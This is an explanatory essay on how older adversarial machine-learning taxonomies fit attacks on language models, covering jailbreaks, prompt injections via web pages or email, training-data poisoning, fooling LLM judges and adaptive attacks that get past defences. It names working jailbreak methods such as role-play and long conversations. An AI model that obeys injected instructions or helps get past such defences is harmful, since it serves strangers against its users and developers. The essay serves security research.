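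The taxonomy still describes adversarial examples used for evasion as similar to the original input, for instance by some distance measure, but few of its real cases fit that description. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, many by people trying to collect unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These people needed the software to accept a false identity and had no reason to keep their pictures close to any original.

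### Language models and the early categories

A jailbreak gets a language model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't alter the model's training, so both are exploratory attacks in the Berkeley taxonomy. Planting documents in the training data, as Souly and colleagues did, is a causative attack. A prompt injection can also be targeted in the taxonomy's sense, as when the attacker emails one person's assistant, or indiscriminate, as when he waits for any agent to visit his web page.

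The payload still matters. An injected instruction is useful to the attacker only if the agent carries it out, and a jailbreak is useful only if the answer correctly gives the forbidden information. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many automatic tests count any answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even a harmless one. Testing an intrusion detector by changing an attack's features, without checking that the attack still works, is a similar mistake.

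These attackers have no original input to stay close to. In image classification, Rando and colleagues explain, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an interesting way to change a classifier's answer, so researchers needed a limit that kept the picture essentially the same. A language model, however, should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so any text that obtains one is a potential attack. A plain request for the forbidden information could serve as the equivalent of Lowd and Meek's ideal spam. But the attacker loses almost nothing by rewording it if the answer is just as useful, so the number of changed words would be a poor measure of his loss.

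The older model assumes one defender and one attacker, but a deployed assistant may serve the developer of the model, the company that built the application and the person using it, while also reading text by strangers. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, and may be pleased with the output, but is usually the victim in a prompt injection. If a user tries to read the company's confidential instructions to the model, the company objects, but the user may see no harm in it.

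The Berkeley game assigns each output a single cost. Modelling an assistant requires a separate cost for each party, and somebody has to decide whose cost takes priority when they conflict. NIST's definition of misuse gives priority to the system's owner, since it covers attempts to get around the owner's restrictions. The definition includes no test of whether those restrictions are reasonable.

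A spam filter could classify a message mostly by its words, but whether text given to a language model is malicious can also depend on its source. "Send me the latest invoice" is an ordinary request from the user but may be an attack if it comes from a web page. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

Distance limits remain useful for some inputs to these models, especially images. An attacker can change an image's pixel values slightly, so gradient methods work on it directly, while text changes only by whole characters or tokens. The attacker might need to keep the change small if a person will also look at the image, such as a moderator who decides whether to publish it. If only the model processes the image, the attacker can submit whatever works best.

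### Why attacks on language models are harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial machine learning has left its earlier problems unsolved and now works on problems it can't clearly define. With image classifiers, the distance limit gave researchers a precise problem, although it remains largely unsolved after a decade. For language models, researchers have to decide what counts as harmful, and they rarely put any limit on the input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

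Even an obvious definition of a successful attack can be wrong. If a test counts any harmful output, a user could succeed by asking the model to repeat harmful text he typed himself, even though he gains nothing from the answer.

The results of these attacks are also hard to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it too. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score by blocking the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. A model that refuses every request also looks safe. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

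It is also hard to know whether a test has found the best attack. For image classifiers, automatic searches outperformed people. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did, using methods such as role-play and long conversations. A language model defence that withstands the available automated attacks may therefore have been tested only against weak ones, as several early defences of image classifiers were.

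Testing a defence properly requires an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. An adaptive attacker moves last, as in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model but not in Dalvi and colleagues' game. This order is more realistic for language models, although the 2017 model's distance limit seldom applies to them.

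Rando and colleagues also considered opposing views. One is that researchers may be struggling because they have finally taken on real security problems. They could still invent simpler ones, such as jailbreaks limited to adding a fixed-length prefix. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accepted that this may be true of typical attacks, but thought the worst case had barely improved. They recommended that researchers state whether each paper addresses a real vulnerability or a scientific question. A paper on a real vulnerability can be valuable without a precise measure of harm, but a paper on a scientific question needs a problem narrow enough to measure progress.

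Companies use several layers of protection and keep some of the details secret. This probably makes attacks more expensive, as Facebook's layers do for spammers. But Rando and colleagues warned that the secrecy also keeps outside researchers from testing these systems thoroughly, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much more expensive attacks have become.
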